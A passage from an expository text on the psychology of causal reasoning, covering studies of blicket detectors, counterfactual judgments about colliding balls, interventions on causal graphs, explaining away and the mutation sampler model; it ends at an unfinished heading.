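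So few trials provide little evidence under weaker assumptions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated the probability that each block is a blicket if the machine's response could depend on the blocks in any way and each block had a prior probability of 1/3. After the sequence with A and B, the probability would be 54% for A and 27% for B. In an earlier experiment with these trials, children called A a blicket 91% of the time and B 16%.

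PC and similar algorithms have the same difficulty, because four trials are too few for a statistical test to detect a dependence. Alison Gopnik and colleagues proposed in 2004 that children might treat a small sample as if it were much larger. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reply that this doesn't explain why people would do it for blickets but not for drugs. If they did it for drugs too, almost any table of patients would convince them that a drug worked.

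Bayes' rule can also help a learner choose between theories. In another experiment, a block failed to activate the machine once and then activated it twice, which is impossible if the machine is always reliable. This single contradiction rules out that theory and leaves the theory that the machine is unreliable. Children still called the block a blicket 78% of the time.

### From one kind of thing to another

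Theories also help people deal with unfamiliar objects. Someone who knows that a cup holds water expects a bowl to hold it too, and someone who has been pricked by a needle will be careful with porcupine quills. Lange and Kording argue that a fixed causal graph is an awkward way to represent this kind of knowledge. A graph of how touching a needle causes pain has no variable for quills. Someone could add one, but the graph doesn't show which arrows it should have.

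One reply is that the knowledge is in the theory, which can be written as a prior over graphs. A theory that sharp, thin objects can pierce skin adds an arrow to the graph for each new object of that kind. If nine in ten such objects have hurt so far, a learner can put the probability that the quill will hurt at about 90% before touching it, just as the students had expectations about a new pencil before testing it. The theory of chemicals and genes applies equally well to one chemical and one gene or to fifty chemicals and a thousand genes.

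Part of the objection still holds under this reply. Griffiths and Tenenbaum themselves say that no single causal graph can express a theory, because a graph describes particular variables and a theory describes kinds of things in general. They compare a theory to a grammar, which determines what sentences are possible but is not itself a sentence. The do-calculus can still calculate the effects of actions from any graph the theory produces, but producing the graph requires a more expressive language than graphs provide.

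The theory also has to group things in a useful way. A knitting needle shares its name with a sewing needle but is much less likely to draw blood, while a quill has a different name and is more dangerous. People seem to use causal information to form such groups:

- Gopnik and colleagues found that children were more likely to treat two objects as blickets if both activated the machine than if they merely looked alike.
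- Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng had adults learn which of 15 chemicals made a plant bloom. The chemicals differed in color and shape, and people generalized over whichever grouping gave the strongest causal relation.
- York Hagmayer and colleagues told some participants that a genetic mutation determined the color of certain molecules. Large white molecules always killed cells, small grey ones never did, and small white and large grey ones each did so half the time. Participants who knew about the mutation grouped the small white molecules with the large white ones.

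### When the mechanism is wrong

A theory that helps people learn quickly can also mislead them. Johnson and Ahn describe a 2002 trial in which duct tape removed 85% of warts, compared with 60% for freezing. They expect most people to doubt this result until they hear the proposed mechanism, in which skin irritation from the tape provokes an immune response that clears the virus.

Suppose the trial's result is 20 times as likely if the tape works as if it doesn't. A reader who thought there was a 1% chance that it works should now put the chance at 17%. A reader who started at 50% because of the proposed mechanism should now put it at 95%. This fits a finding by Jonathan Fugelsang and Valerie Thompson that covariation changes people's judgments more when they know of a plausible mechanism. But later trials that compared duct tape with a placebo found no clear benefit, so anyone who had accepted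 the immune explanation would have been more confident in a treatment that probably doesn't work.

People can also keep believing in a mechanism despite contrary evidence. Fugelsang and others found in 2004 that both scientists and laypeople are more likely to discount data that conflict with their causal theory than data that agree with it. Some resistance is reasonable. If someone is 90% sure of a theory and gets a result that is four times as likely if the theory is false, their confidence should fall only to 69%. But three independent results like that should lower it to 12%. A person who dismisses each one as a flawed study, because they think the theory is probably true, will still be 90% sure after the third.

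Griffiths and Tenenbaum acknowledge that people who start with a wrong theory can reason correctly from a great deal of data and still reach false conclusions. In the extreme case, the theory excludes the true graph, which then has a prior probability of zero that no evidence can raise.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, explain step by step how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

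The illusion often does no harm. A person can flush a toilet knowing only that the handle makes the water run. Johnson and Ahn note that people can believe in a mechanism without knowing its details. The illusion matters more when someone has to repair the toilet, or when a vague sense of understanding is the main reason for believing that a treatment works.

### Causal knowledge from other people

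People can get much of the detail they lack from someone else, such as a plumber. The children in the blicket experiments also depended on what others told them. Before the test trials in the three-block experiment, the experimenter explained that blickets make the machine go and that only a few of the blocks were blickets, and demonstrated that one blicket was enough. Griffiths and colleagues cite later work showing that children drew the right conclusion about B only if they had a rule of this kind. The children needed only two trials because the experimenter had already given them most of the theory.

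Testimony can also settle questions that observation leaves open, such as whether the battery powers the headlights or the headlights charge the battery. Its strength as evidence depends on how the speaker found out. Suppose two friends recommend a remedy, and each would be four times as likely to recommend it if it works as if it doesn't. If they formed their opinions independently, their advice multiplies the odds that it works by 16. If the second friend is only repeating the first, then the first friend's opinion caused the second's, and their combined advice multiplies the odds by only 4.

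Teaching can also limit what children discover. Children who learn from someone else what a toy does explore it less and are less likely to find its other functions. Exploring less saves time if the teacher has shown them everything the toy does.

People can also copy what works without knowing why. In a 2019 experiment, 140 students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes held a weight that could slide in or out. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and an off-center arrangement can help it speed up at the start. The fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

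The students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. In half of the chains, each student saw only the previous student's last two wheels and their scores. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 meters an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible 154 or so. Each student also judged which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got an average of 4.6 right and the fifth got 4.5. So the wheels had improved by over 70% of the possible amount, although the students understood them no better.

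In the other 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Passing on theories had no clear effect on how fast the wheels improved and little effect on understanding. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, while 32 received one that covered a single factor and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the hub mostly built balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on test questions about that factor, and worse on questions about off-center weights. Students who inherited a theory about off-center weights showed the opposite pattern.

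This is probably because a theory influenced which wheels students tried. Some students without a theory also happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood the first factor better than the second.

Even students without a theory tended to place the extra weight toward the upper right, where it helps the wheel start. They had some useful intuitions, so the experiment doesn't show that designs improve through blind trial and error. The task also required little understanding, because each student could see how fast two wheels had gone, copy the better one, and make a small change. That works as long as the track stays the same. On a much longer track, the push at the start would matter less and a wheel with its weights near the hub would have more of an advantage. A student who understood both factors could change the design in advance, while one who had only copied it would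 need a new series of trials.

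## How people decide what caused a single event

P(y|do(x)) helps answer general questions, such as "Does smoking cause cancer?", but it doesn't answer questions about one event, such as "What caused this crash?" In the invented smoking data, 53% of people would get cancer if everyone smoked and 37% if nobody did. If smoking never prevents cancer, 37 of every 53 people who would get cancer if everyone smoked would get it anyway, but we can't tell from the two rates which ones.

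### Seeing one thing move another

People sometimes seem to see the cause of an event without working it out. In the 1940s, the psychologist Albert Michotte showed observers a black square that slid up to a red square and stopped. The red square then moved off at the same speed. Observers reported that the black square had knocked the red one away, although both were lines painted on a turning disc and seen through a slit. In many of Michotte's experiments, the only observers were Michotte and two colleagues, so White (2025), in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, repeated some of them with 50 people.

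The impression that the black square launches the red one depends on timing. Michotte reported that it weakened when the red square waited about 70 milliseconds before moving, and disappeared by 154 milliseconds. At around 100 milliseconds, the red square seemed to stick to the black one briefly before leaving. White's participants rated how strongly they agreed that the black square had made the red one move by bumping into it. The average rating fell from 8.5 with no delay to 6.2 at 67 milliseconds, but then stayed near 5, the middle of the scale, up to the longest delay of 200 milliseconds. White suggests that after a long delay people may no longer see one square launch the other, but still think that it must have done so.

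Findings conflict on whether a gap between the objects prevents the impression of causation. White notes in an earlier paper that in several studies a gap removed or greatly weakened the impression, but Michotte sometimes found it across a substantial gap.

Nearby events also matter. In one of White's displays, five squares set off one after another at regular intervals, the red one last. The black square still arrived just as the red one left, but the average rating was 2.9, compared with 8.6 for the ordinary display. Perhaps the red square seemed about to move anyway.

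Realistic motion strengthens the impression of causation. In *Phenomenal Causality and Sensory Realism*, Meding, Bruijns and colleagues (2020) showed nine people lifelike billiard balls. Participants gave lower causal ratings to balls that moved like Michotte's squares than to plain discs, but their ratings were higher when the balls also rebounded and slid as real balls do.

When a moving black square hits a stationary red one, the black square stops and the red one starts moving. By Newton's third law, they push on each other equally hard, so the red square stopped the black one just as much as the black square set the red one moving. White points out that people don't report seeing the red square stop the black one, and that they wrongly judge the black square to exert more force. Counterfactual reasoning doesn't explain this asymmetry, because it supports both causal claims. The red square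 would have stayed still without the black one, and the black square would have kept going without the red one.

### Three steps to a counterfactual

Suppose a car traveling at 60 km/h hits a fallen tree that the driver first saw from 40 meters away. In a simple model,

stopping distance in meters = 0.8 × speed + u

Here u represents the tires, the road surface and the driver's reactions, and is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. Investigators work out from the damage that this car needed 55 meters to stop. The speed limit was 40. Pearl's method for finding out whether the car would have hit the tree at that speed has three steps:

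1. Update on what happened. Since 55 = 0.8 × 60 + u, u was 7, which means that conditions were worse than average.
2. Intervene. Replace whatever determined the car's speed with speed = 40, and keep u at 7.
3. Recompute. The stopping distance is 0.8 × 40 + 7 = 39 meters, so the car would have stopped a meter short of the tree.

At 45 km/h, this car would have needed 43 meters to stop and would have hit the tree. But P(crash|do(speed = 45)) is only 30%, because a car at that speed needs more than 40 meters only if u is above 4. The 30% describes cars in general, while step 1 adds what the investigators know about this car. If the evidence doesn't determine u exactly, step 1 assigns a probability to each possible value, and the final answer is a probability too.

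Courts make a similar comparison. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes two legal tests. The but-for test is about what would have happened without the defendant's action, and the reasonable person test is about how a reasonable person would have acted in the same situation. The crash wouldn't have happened if the driver had stayed at home, so driving at all passes the but-for test. A reasonable person would have been going at 40, so under the second test the blame falls on the extra speed.

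### When a backup cause is ready

Now suppose a second tree had fallen five meters behind the first. By the but-for test, neither tree caused the damage, because without the first tree the car would have hit the second, and without the second it would still have hit the first.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation repairs this by holding some of the facts fixed. In a simplified version that Halpern published in 2015, X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

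- X and the outcome both happened.
- If some set of other variables had kept the values they actually had, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
- X includes nothing unnecessary, so no part of it meets the second condition alone.

The but-for test is the special case where the set is empty. To apply the definition to the trees, we need equations that include which tree the car hit:

- hits first tree = first tree is there
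- hits second tree = second tree is there, and the car doesn't hit the first
- damage = hits first tree or hits second tree

The car never hit the second tree. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first tree, the car hits nothing and there is no damage, so the first tree is a cause. The second tree is not a cause, because removing it makes no difference whichever facts we hold fixed, since the car still hits the first tree.

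This works only because the model includes the two collisions. With the single equation "damage = first tree or second tree", the trees are interchangeable, and only the pair counts as a cause. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing how the damage came about, as well as what it depended on.

Simultaneous causes are harder to handle. If two stones hit a bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to break it, most people would say that both caused it to break. Under the 2015 version, each stone is only part of a cause. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version counts each stone as a cause, because it also lets us consider what would happen if the other stone had missed.

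### Imagining the scene without one ball

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) note in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* that a definition of causation that agrees with intuition in every case has proved hard to find. They propose a model that gives degrees of causation instead of a yes or no. Their participants watched films of billiard ball A colliding with ball B, and judged whether A had caused B to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so.

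The model removes A from the scene and simulates where B would have gone. Because people can't predict B's path exactly, each of the 1,000 simulations repeatedly makes small random changes to B's direction. In one film, B missed the gate after the collision, but without A it went through in 572 of the simulations. The model therefore assigns a 57% probability that A prevented B from going through.

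In a preliminary study with 18 films, 41 people judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A, and another 41 judged what A had caused or prevented. The two groups' average judgments had a correlation of 0.96. But the films also differed in what visibly happened, so a second study used pairs of films with identical collisions. In both films of one pair, A knocks B through the gate. In the first film, a brick would have blocked B's original path, while in the second the brick is somewhere else and B would have gone in anyway. Participants gave A much more credit in the first film. The forces between the balls are the same in both films, so a theory based only on those forces can't explain the difference.

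All 82 participants in that study made both kinds of judgment. The correlation was 0.99 for those who answered the counterfactual questions first and 0.92 for those who answered the causal questions first. The first group had also seen what would have happened without A. Answering counterfactual questions first may therefore have made people's causal judgments fit the model slightly better, but the fit was close even when the causal questions came first.

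Eye movements suggest that people imagine these alternatives without being told to. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) recorded where people looked while watching such films. When people had to judge what A caused, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A. The share was 8% when they only had to judge how close B came to the middle of the gate or how clearly it missed (both figures from Gerstenberg's 2024 review). Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2024) found that people's eyes also follow events they imagine while looking at a blank screen.

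However, before the collision, people can only predict where B would go without A. To separate predictions from counterfactuals, *What would have happened?* used films in which a block in front of the gate sometimes moved. Someone who expects the block to stay might predict that B won't get through, then see the block move and realize that B would have gotten through without A. The study found that such predictions were not enough to explain causal judgments, and that counterfactuals were needed. In Pearl's terms, people seem to carry out step 1, using what they have learned about the particular case.

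With two possible causes, people consider more than whether the outcome would have been different. Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 41 people 32 films in which balls A and B could both affect a third ball, E, and asked how responsible each was for what happened to E. The model now included three tests:

- Whether: would E have done something different if the ball had been absent?
- How: would a small change in the ball's starting position have changed exactly when or where E went?
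- Sufficient: would the ball have made the difference if the other one had been absent?

| Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a chain by hitting a second ball, which hits E | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second ball in that chain | No | Yes | No |
| Knocks away a ball that would have blocked E | Yes | No | No |
| Hits E just before a backup ball would have | No | Yes | Yes |
| The backup ball | No | No | No |

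The "whether" test alone correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings. Adding "how" raised the correlation to 0.82, and adding "sufficient" raised it to 0.87. A rival model based only on visible features, such as speed and contact, reached 0.77. People also differed in what they cared about. Some gave almost no credit to a ball that cleared the way for E without touching it, while others gave it a lot.

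The backup case remains a problem for the model. The weights that best fit all the films give

rating = 11 + 29 × whether + 25 × how + 32 × sufficient

For the ball that hit E first, "whether" is only 0.23, since the backup would probably have knocked E in. The predicted rating is therefore about 75 out of 100, but almost everyone rated the ball close to 100. Halpern and Pearl's definition fits these ratings better because, under it, the backup doesn't make the first ball any less of a cause. But the definition can't reproduce intermediate ratings.

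### The match and the oxygen

A forest fire needs both a lit match and oxygen. Both pass the but-for test and are actual causes, but people say the match caused the fire. Gerstenberg and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about particular balls. They cite earlier studies showing that which cause people choose depends on how normal each one is and how the causes combine.

In a factory that keeps oxygen out of a room because its machines give off sparks, people would probably blame a fire on an air leak rather than on the sparks, which are there every day. In an ordinary room, where oxygen is always present, they would probably blame the spark. Burning works the same way in both rooms, so the difference in blame comes from what is normal in each.

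To explain why this forest burned when others didn't, it makes sense to name the abnormal condition, because all of them contained oxygen. The abnormal condition is also often something people could have prevented. But it is the wrong answer for other purposes, such as smothering a small fire with a blanket, where the oxygen matters.

Normality also limits which absences people count as causes. If a plant dies because nobody watered it, people blame the gardener, who was supposed to water it, even though any of the neighbors could have saved it.

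### Large contributors and average effects

The forum writer tailcalled argues that looking for "the" cause of an outcome differs from estimating average effects. On this view, an outcome is typically a sum of many contributions, most negligible and a few very large, and people want to find the large ones. Someone with a complete causal model could set each variable to zero in turn and rank the results. But such a model would have to cover almost everything, and the main cause might be something nobody thought to include. tailcalled suggests looking for the most extreme things that happened, or tracing backward from the outcome, with records detailed enough to account for the whole outcome.

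Suppose a supermarket's electricity bill is $10,000 higher than usual. Meters on each appliance show that one freezer accounts for $9,000 of the increase, and the manager finds a crack in its door seal. A survey of 1,000 supermarkets might include only one cracked seal, or none, so it would measure the effects of common things, such as store size, much more accurately than the effect of a cracked seal. In this case, tailcalled is right that the manager should read the meters.

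The method works here because the meter readings add up to the bill. When causes combine in other ways, it may not be possible to divide the effect into shares and rank them. Removing either the match or the oxygen would have prevented the whole fire, so each gets a 100% share of the damage and their shares add up to 200%. The shares of the two fallen trees add up to 0%, because the car would have been just as damaged if only one of them had fallen. Even when contributions do add up, the manager has to measure how far each one is from its usual level, because the largest item on the bill may be the same every month.

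A few contributions must also be much larger than the rest. Lange and Kording think this is true of most everyday events, if people describe them in the right terms. For example, a vase broke because the cat knocked it off the shelf, although a physicist could describe the same event as cracks spreading through many molecules. But a person's height depends on thousands of genetic variants with small effects, and a better description probably wouldn't reduce them to two or three. tailcalled treats a long list of factors as evidence that someone framed the analysis poorly, which makes it hard to test the claim that a few factors dominate.

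The method is also vulnerable to confounding. The meters measure each appliance's use directly, so they leave no doubt about where the electricity went, but they don't show why the freezer used so much. Suppose a heat wave made the freezer work harder and also cracked its seal. If the freezer would have used $8,000 more electricity than usual even with a sound seal, the crack added only $1,000, and a new seal won't help much in the next heat wave. tailcalled recognizes that the root cause may be an outside variable that changes several things inside a system at once, but such a variable is a confounder. To estimate the crack's effect, the manager could check how much electricity similar freezers with sound seals used in the same heat, but that means estimating an average effect after all.

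## Whether people reason as the do-operator prescribes

A manager who knows that the freezer's cracked seal raised the bill still has to predict what a new seal would do. Given a causal graph, the do-operator's rule for such predictions is to delete the arrows into the variable being set and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. Psychologists have tested whether people follow this rule by giving them a graph and some records, then asking what they would expect after observing a variable's value and after setting it themselves.

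### Setting the level of a blood substance

Waldmann and Hagmayer ran four experiments of this kind with students in Göttingen. In the second, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Some learned that pixin is a common cause of sonin and xanthan. The others learned of a chain in which sonin causes pixin and pixin causes xanthan. Everyone then got the same list of 20 chimpanzees. Eight had raised levels of all three substances and eight had normal levels of all three. In the remaining four, either sonin or xanthan differed from the other two substances.

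The students then imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have raised xanthan. In the seeing questions, the animals happened to have raised or normal sonin, while in the doing questions, an injection had raised or lowered it.

In the list, pixin is raised half the time, and each of the other two substances matches it 90% of the time. With pixin as the common cause, seeing raised sonin makes raised pixin 90% likely, but injecting sonin says nothing about pixin:

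P(xanthan | sonin) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(xanthan | do(sonin)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The correct answers are about 16 and 10 animals. In the chain, the injection affects xanthan further down, so both answers are 16. The table shows the students' average answers, with the correct ones in parentheses.

| | Common cause | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sonin seen to be raised | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
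| Sonin raised by injection | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Sonin seen to be normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Sonin lowered by injection | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

Both groups had the same data, so the difference between 9.0 and 14.0 must come from the graph. Someone who had learned only which substances occur together would have given the same answer in both columns, and the same answer for seeing as for doing.

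The clearest error is the answer of 6.3 after lowering sonin. Lowering sonin doesn't affect pixin, so 10 animals should still have raised xanthan. Waldmann and Hagmayer point out that the students had never seen a normal level go down, and some students in the first experiment thought that lowering one substance might push the other below normal too. Some may also have answered the doing question as if it were a seeing question. That would explain the low answer after lowering, but it would also have pushed the answer after raising above 10, and that answer averaged 9.0.

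The first experiment used five substances and causes that never failed, so every animal on the list had either all five raised or none. In one version, pixin raised both histamine and xanthan, and xanthan raised sonin. When the 25 students who read this version imagined seeing raised histamine, they expected raised sonin in 17.4 of 20 animals. When they imagined injecting histamine, they expected raised sonin in 8.5. The correct answers are 20 and 10. The students can't have taken their second answer from the list, because no animal there had raised histamine without raised sonin.

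In the other version, histamine also affected sonin through a longer route, and students correctly gave almost the same answer for seeing and injecting, 17.4 and 17.7. When the injection lowered histamine, the correct answer was again 10, because pixin could still raise sonin without histamine, but students answered 3.6. They may have followed the route through histamine and forgotten the other one.

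An answer near 10 could also be a guess of "half". To check this, Waldmann and Hagmayer told 32 students about a bacterium that gives dogs both stomach trouble and antibodies. In one group's records, 16 of 20 dogs were infected, and in the other's, 4 of 20. The students then estimated how many of 20 dogs would have antibodies after a substance gave them all stomach trouble. The first group's average answer was 13.3, and the correct answer was 15. The second group's average was 8.3, and the correct answer was 5. So the students used the infection rate, but not enough. The last experiment varied the strength of the causal links instead. The correct answers were 5 and 10, and the students' averages were 7.3 and 8.6, which is only weak evidence that they took the strengths into account.

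These results allow a rough estimate of how completely people delete an arrow. In the common-cause condition with the chimpanzees, seeing raised rather than normal sonin changed the average answer by 11.5 animals. Raising rather than lowering sonin by injection should have made no difference, but it changed the average answer by 2.8. The students therefore removed about three-quarters of the association. They removed between 73% and 79% of it in every other condition where the action should have made no difference, except one in which they removed all of it.

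Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.9 animals around the average of 9.0, so some students probably applied the rule and others didn't, rather than all applying it in part. The students had the graph and the records in front of them while they answered, which made the task easier than most decisions outside a laboratory.

People also seem to apply the rule to their own choices. Suppose tea drinkers sleep well, either because tea relaxes them or because relaxed people like tea and also sleep well. If Anna drinks tea, that is equally good evidence in both cases that she is relaxed. But if she drinks it because a researcher told her to, it is evidence only in the first case. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews a 2009 experiment by York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman that used two graphs of this form.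 Participants drew the same conclusion under both graphs when they merely observed the action, but different conclusions when someone had chosen the action or had no choice about it.

### Undoing an event

People can also intervene in their imagination. In Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals, supposing that an event had not happened means cutting it off from its causes and leaving those causes unchanged. Psychologists call this undoing, and in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) predict that people will answer counterfactual questions this way.

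Suppose A happens half the time and causes B 80% of the time, and nothing else causes B. Someone who sees that B is absent should lower their estimate of A's probability to 17%, but someone who prevents B should leave it at 50%.

In a 2005 experiment, Waldmann and Hagmayer told people that A causes B most of the time, that B causes C most of the time, and that A and C had both happened. They then asked about the absence of B, and reported that participants were more likely to infer that A had happened if something had prevented B than if someone had merely observed that B did not happen. This difference is in the direction that the do-operator prescribes.

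Ordinary counterfactual questions don't usually specify what would have kept the event from happening. For example, a captain orders two soldiers, Bob and Carl, to shoot Dan, and both obey. Would Dan have died if Bob hadn't shot? Carl would still have killed him if Bob alone had disobeyed, but Dan would have lived if the captain had never given the order. Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado found that people's answers to a question like this depend on whether they first have to say what would have caused Bob not to shoot. Those who do tend to imagine that the earlier causes were different too.

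*Causal Explanations in Counterfactual Reasoning* (Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann, 2009) describes the experimental support for strict undoing as mixed. But people who think back to the captain are answering a different question, about a world where the order was never given, rather than failing to follow the do-operator. The English sentence allows both readings.

### Too little explaining away

When two independent causes can each produce an effect, learning that one of them occurred should make the other less likely. In a 1995 study by Morris and Larrick, which Ambuehl and colleagues review, people read an essay that praised Fidel Castro. There was a 50% chance that its author had chosen what to write. Otherwise, someone had assigned a position for or against Castro, with equal probability.

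Suppose a reader thinks beforehand that 20% of authors favor Castro, and that an author who is free to choose writes a pro-Castro essay with probability 0.75 if they favor him and 0.25 if they don't. Reading a pro-Castro essay then raises the probability that its author favors Castro to 43%. If the reader learns that the author had no choice, that probability should fall back to 20%. Participants' belief did drop considerably when they learned this.

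However, people usually make such adjustments too small. Suppose two causes are each present half the time and each produce the effect with probability 0.8, while the background produces it with probability 0.2. If the effect has occurred, the probability that the first cause is present is 81% when the second is absent and 54% when the second is present. People's answers tend to differ by less than these 27 points. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) also describes people as explaining away, but less than the causal structure implies.

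People also violate the Markov condition. Under this condition, once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects provide further information about it. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) describes a scenario in which students learn that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. If interest rates are known to be low, the level of savings is irrelevant to predicting the deficit, yet students think a small deficit is more likely when savings are high. They make the same mistake with causal chains, letting the first variable influence their prediction of the third even when they know the second. They also treat two independent causes of an effect as if they tended to occur together, which partly accounts for why they explain away too little.

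These Markov violations vary in size. Rehder and Waldmann (2017), in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, found average differences of 6 and 15 percentage points in two conditions where the correct difference was zero. Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie found differences of 19 and 13 points in two studies. They had concluded in a 2014 review that people's judgments usually move in the right direction but reliably violate the Markov condition. Rehder and Waldmann's participants did better when they learned from sample cases than from a verbal description, though Ambuehl and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

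People can respect the Markov condition in simpler settings. When causes never failed, participants in a 2011 study gave almost no weight to the variables that the condition makes irrelevant. In another study, participants earned more if they picked the causal model that fitted a set of correlations. About two-thirds consistently chose correctly when the right choice depended on recognizing that holding the middle variable of a chain fixed blocks the first variable's influence on the last.

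The direction of a causal arrow can also affect judgments when it shouldn't. In 1980 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people which is more likely, that a blue-eyed mother has a blue-eyed daughter or that a blue-eyed girl has a blue-eyed mother. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are equal, but most people chose the first. One explanation is that people forget the father when they reason from mother to daughter, but not when they reason from daughter to mother.

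### Are people using a richer graph?

Some of these answers may be correct for a graph that the experimenter didn't draw. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of jogging, which makes people fitter and helps them lose weight. If jogging is the only common cause of fitness and weight loss, the two should be unrelated among people who jog. But some joggers also cycle, which affects both. A participant who remembers this will correctly expect the fitter joggers to have lost more weight.

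In a 2013 study, Park and Sloman tested this explanation by varying whether two effects shared a mechanism. Some participants read that strong sunlight makes people in Africa wear both sunglasses and long sleeves. Others read that people wore the sleeves to protect against malaria. When two effects share a mechanism, anything that disables it removes both. On a cloudy day, for example, people might wear neither, so the absence of long sleeves suggests there was little sun.

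A hypothetical example shows how large this influence could be. If the sun is strong on 80% of days, and people wear each item 90% of the time on those days and 20% of the time on others, the chance of sunglasses is 76% overall but only 43% among people without long sleeves.

Across several examples like this, participants who learned that the second effect was absent lowered their estimate of the first from 75.8 to 66.5 when the two effects shared a mechanism, but only from 75.1 to 72.0 when the mechanisms differed. So about two-thirds of the apparent error depended on what participants believed about the mechanism, and that part probably shouldn't be called an error.

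Hidden causes are too easy to invent, though. Choosing a different strength for the sunlight could justify almost any answer between 43 and 76, so the explanation needs tests like Park and Sloman's, which vary the mechanism. The explanation also has trouble with cases where nothing suggests a hidden cause. Rehder found Markov violations in 2014 even with abstract variables. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning*, a study of how people reason with "if" sentences, raises a similar difficulty. People don't turn on sprinklers in the rain, so they have reason to expect rain and sprinklers to occur separately. But it is hard to think of a reason why a person's car would be less likely to break down on days when they oversleep.

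### Imagining a few typical cases

Another explanation is that people use the right graph but cut the calculation short. Davis and Rehder proposed in 2020 that people don't compute probabilities from a graph directly, but imagine concrete cases and count them. Their model, the mutation sampler, works as follows:

1. The reasoner starts with a case in which every variable is present or every variable is absent, with equal chances.
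2. The reasoner considers changing one variable, picked at random.
3. If the changed case is at least as probable as the current one, the reasoner moves to it. If it is, say, a third as probable, the reasoner moves to it with probability 1/3 and otherwise counts the current case again.
4. After repeating this several times, the reasoner answers from the proportions among the imagined cases. If none of them fits the question, the answer is 50%.

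Over thousands of steps, this procedure gives the correct probabilities. But in Davis and Rehder's analysis, a series of 12.7 cases, on average, best matched people's answers, and in a series that short, too many cases resemble the starting point.

Suppose a cause is present half the time, and each of its two effects is present 75% of the time with the cause and 25% without it. Given the cause, the first effect has a probability of 75% whether or not the second is present. Now suppose many people each imagine 12 cases, and we pool the cases. When the cause is present in the pooled cases, the first effect is present 79% of the time if the second effect is also present and 75% of the time if it is not. This difference violates the Markov condition, and it arises because half of the people started with a case in which the cause and both effects were present.

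Individual reasoners do worse because they often never imagine the cases they need. In *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023) simulated 10,000 series of 12 cases for the question of how likely the first effect is when the cause is present and the second effect is absent. In 39% of the series, no case met those conditions, so the answer was 50%. In another 33%, the first effect was present in every case that met them, so the answer was 100%. In 10%, it was absent from every such case, so the answer was 0%. Only 18% of the series included matching cases both with and without the first effect.

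People rarely answer 0% or 100%, so the original model gets the spread of answers wrong even where it gets the average right. Kolvoort and colleagues fix this with a revised model that combines the imagined cases with a prior expectation about the answer, so a person who has imagined one relevant case gives a moderate estimate. The revised model also accounts for the many people who answer exactly 50%.

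Davis and Rehder showed that starting with typical cases generally makes a short series more accurate, because typical cases are usually the most probable ones. If so, Markov violations are a side effect of a method that saves effort and works well overall.

The sampler also implies that the violations should disappear when no case is typical, and Rehder tested this with 112 students in New York. In the scenario, low interest rates again caused small trade deficits and high retirement savings, but now both of these also affected job mobility. For half of the students, every cause made its effects more likely. For the rest, either small trade deficits or high retirement savings prevented job mobility instead. No case then fits all four links, because low interest rates promote job mobility through one effect and prevent it through the other, so the reasoner has no obvious place to start.

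In both versions, deficits and savings are independent once the interest rate is known. The average violation of this independence was 9.6 points when all the links were positive and 2.5 points when one was negative. The two groups with a negative link had fewer than 30 students each, so a small violation may remain. But hidden causes can't easily explain the drop, because a hidden factor that ties deficits to savings should have done so in both versions, since the links from interest rates were the same.

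The result doesn't separate the sampler as clearly from association, the simplest explanation. On that account, people expect causally linked variables to be present together, whatever the arrows imply. Rehder and Waldmann call this a "rich-get-richer" principle. Someone who reasons this way could connect deficits and savings positively through interest rates and negatively through job mobility, and the two connections would roughly cancel. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), which compares people's answers with those of AI systems, describes the sampler as a way to capture associative reasoning. But association can't be the whole explanation, because someone using it alone would give the same answer for injecting sonin as for seeing it.

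According to the sampler model, people in a hurry should imagine fewer cases and make larger errors. But Ambuehl and colleagues report that neither Markov violations nor weak explaining away seems to depend on time pressure. The model could still be right if people stop after about a dozen cases even when they have plenty of time.

Ambuehl and colleagues think that none of these explanations covers all the findings, and that more than one could be true. Park and Sloman's participants still lowered their estimates by about 3 points when the mechanisms differed, so sampling or association may also contribute even where hidden causes explain most of the effect.

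### Choosing what to do

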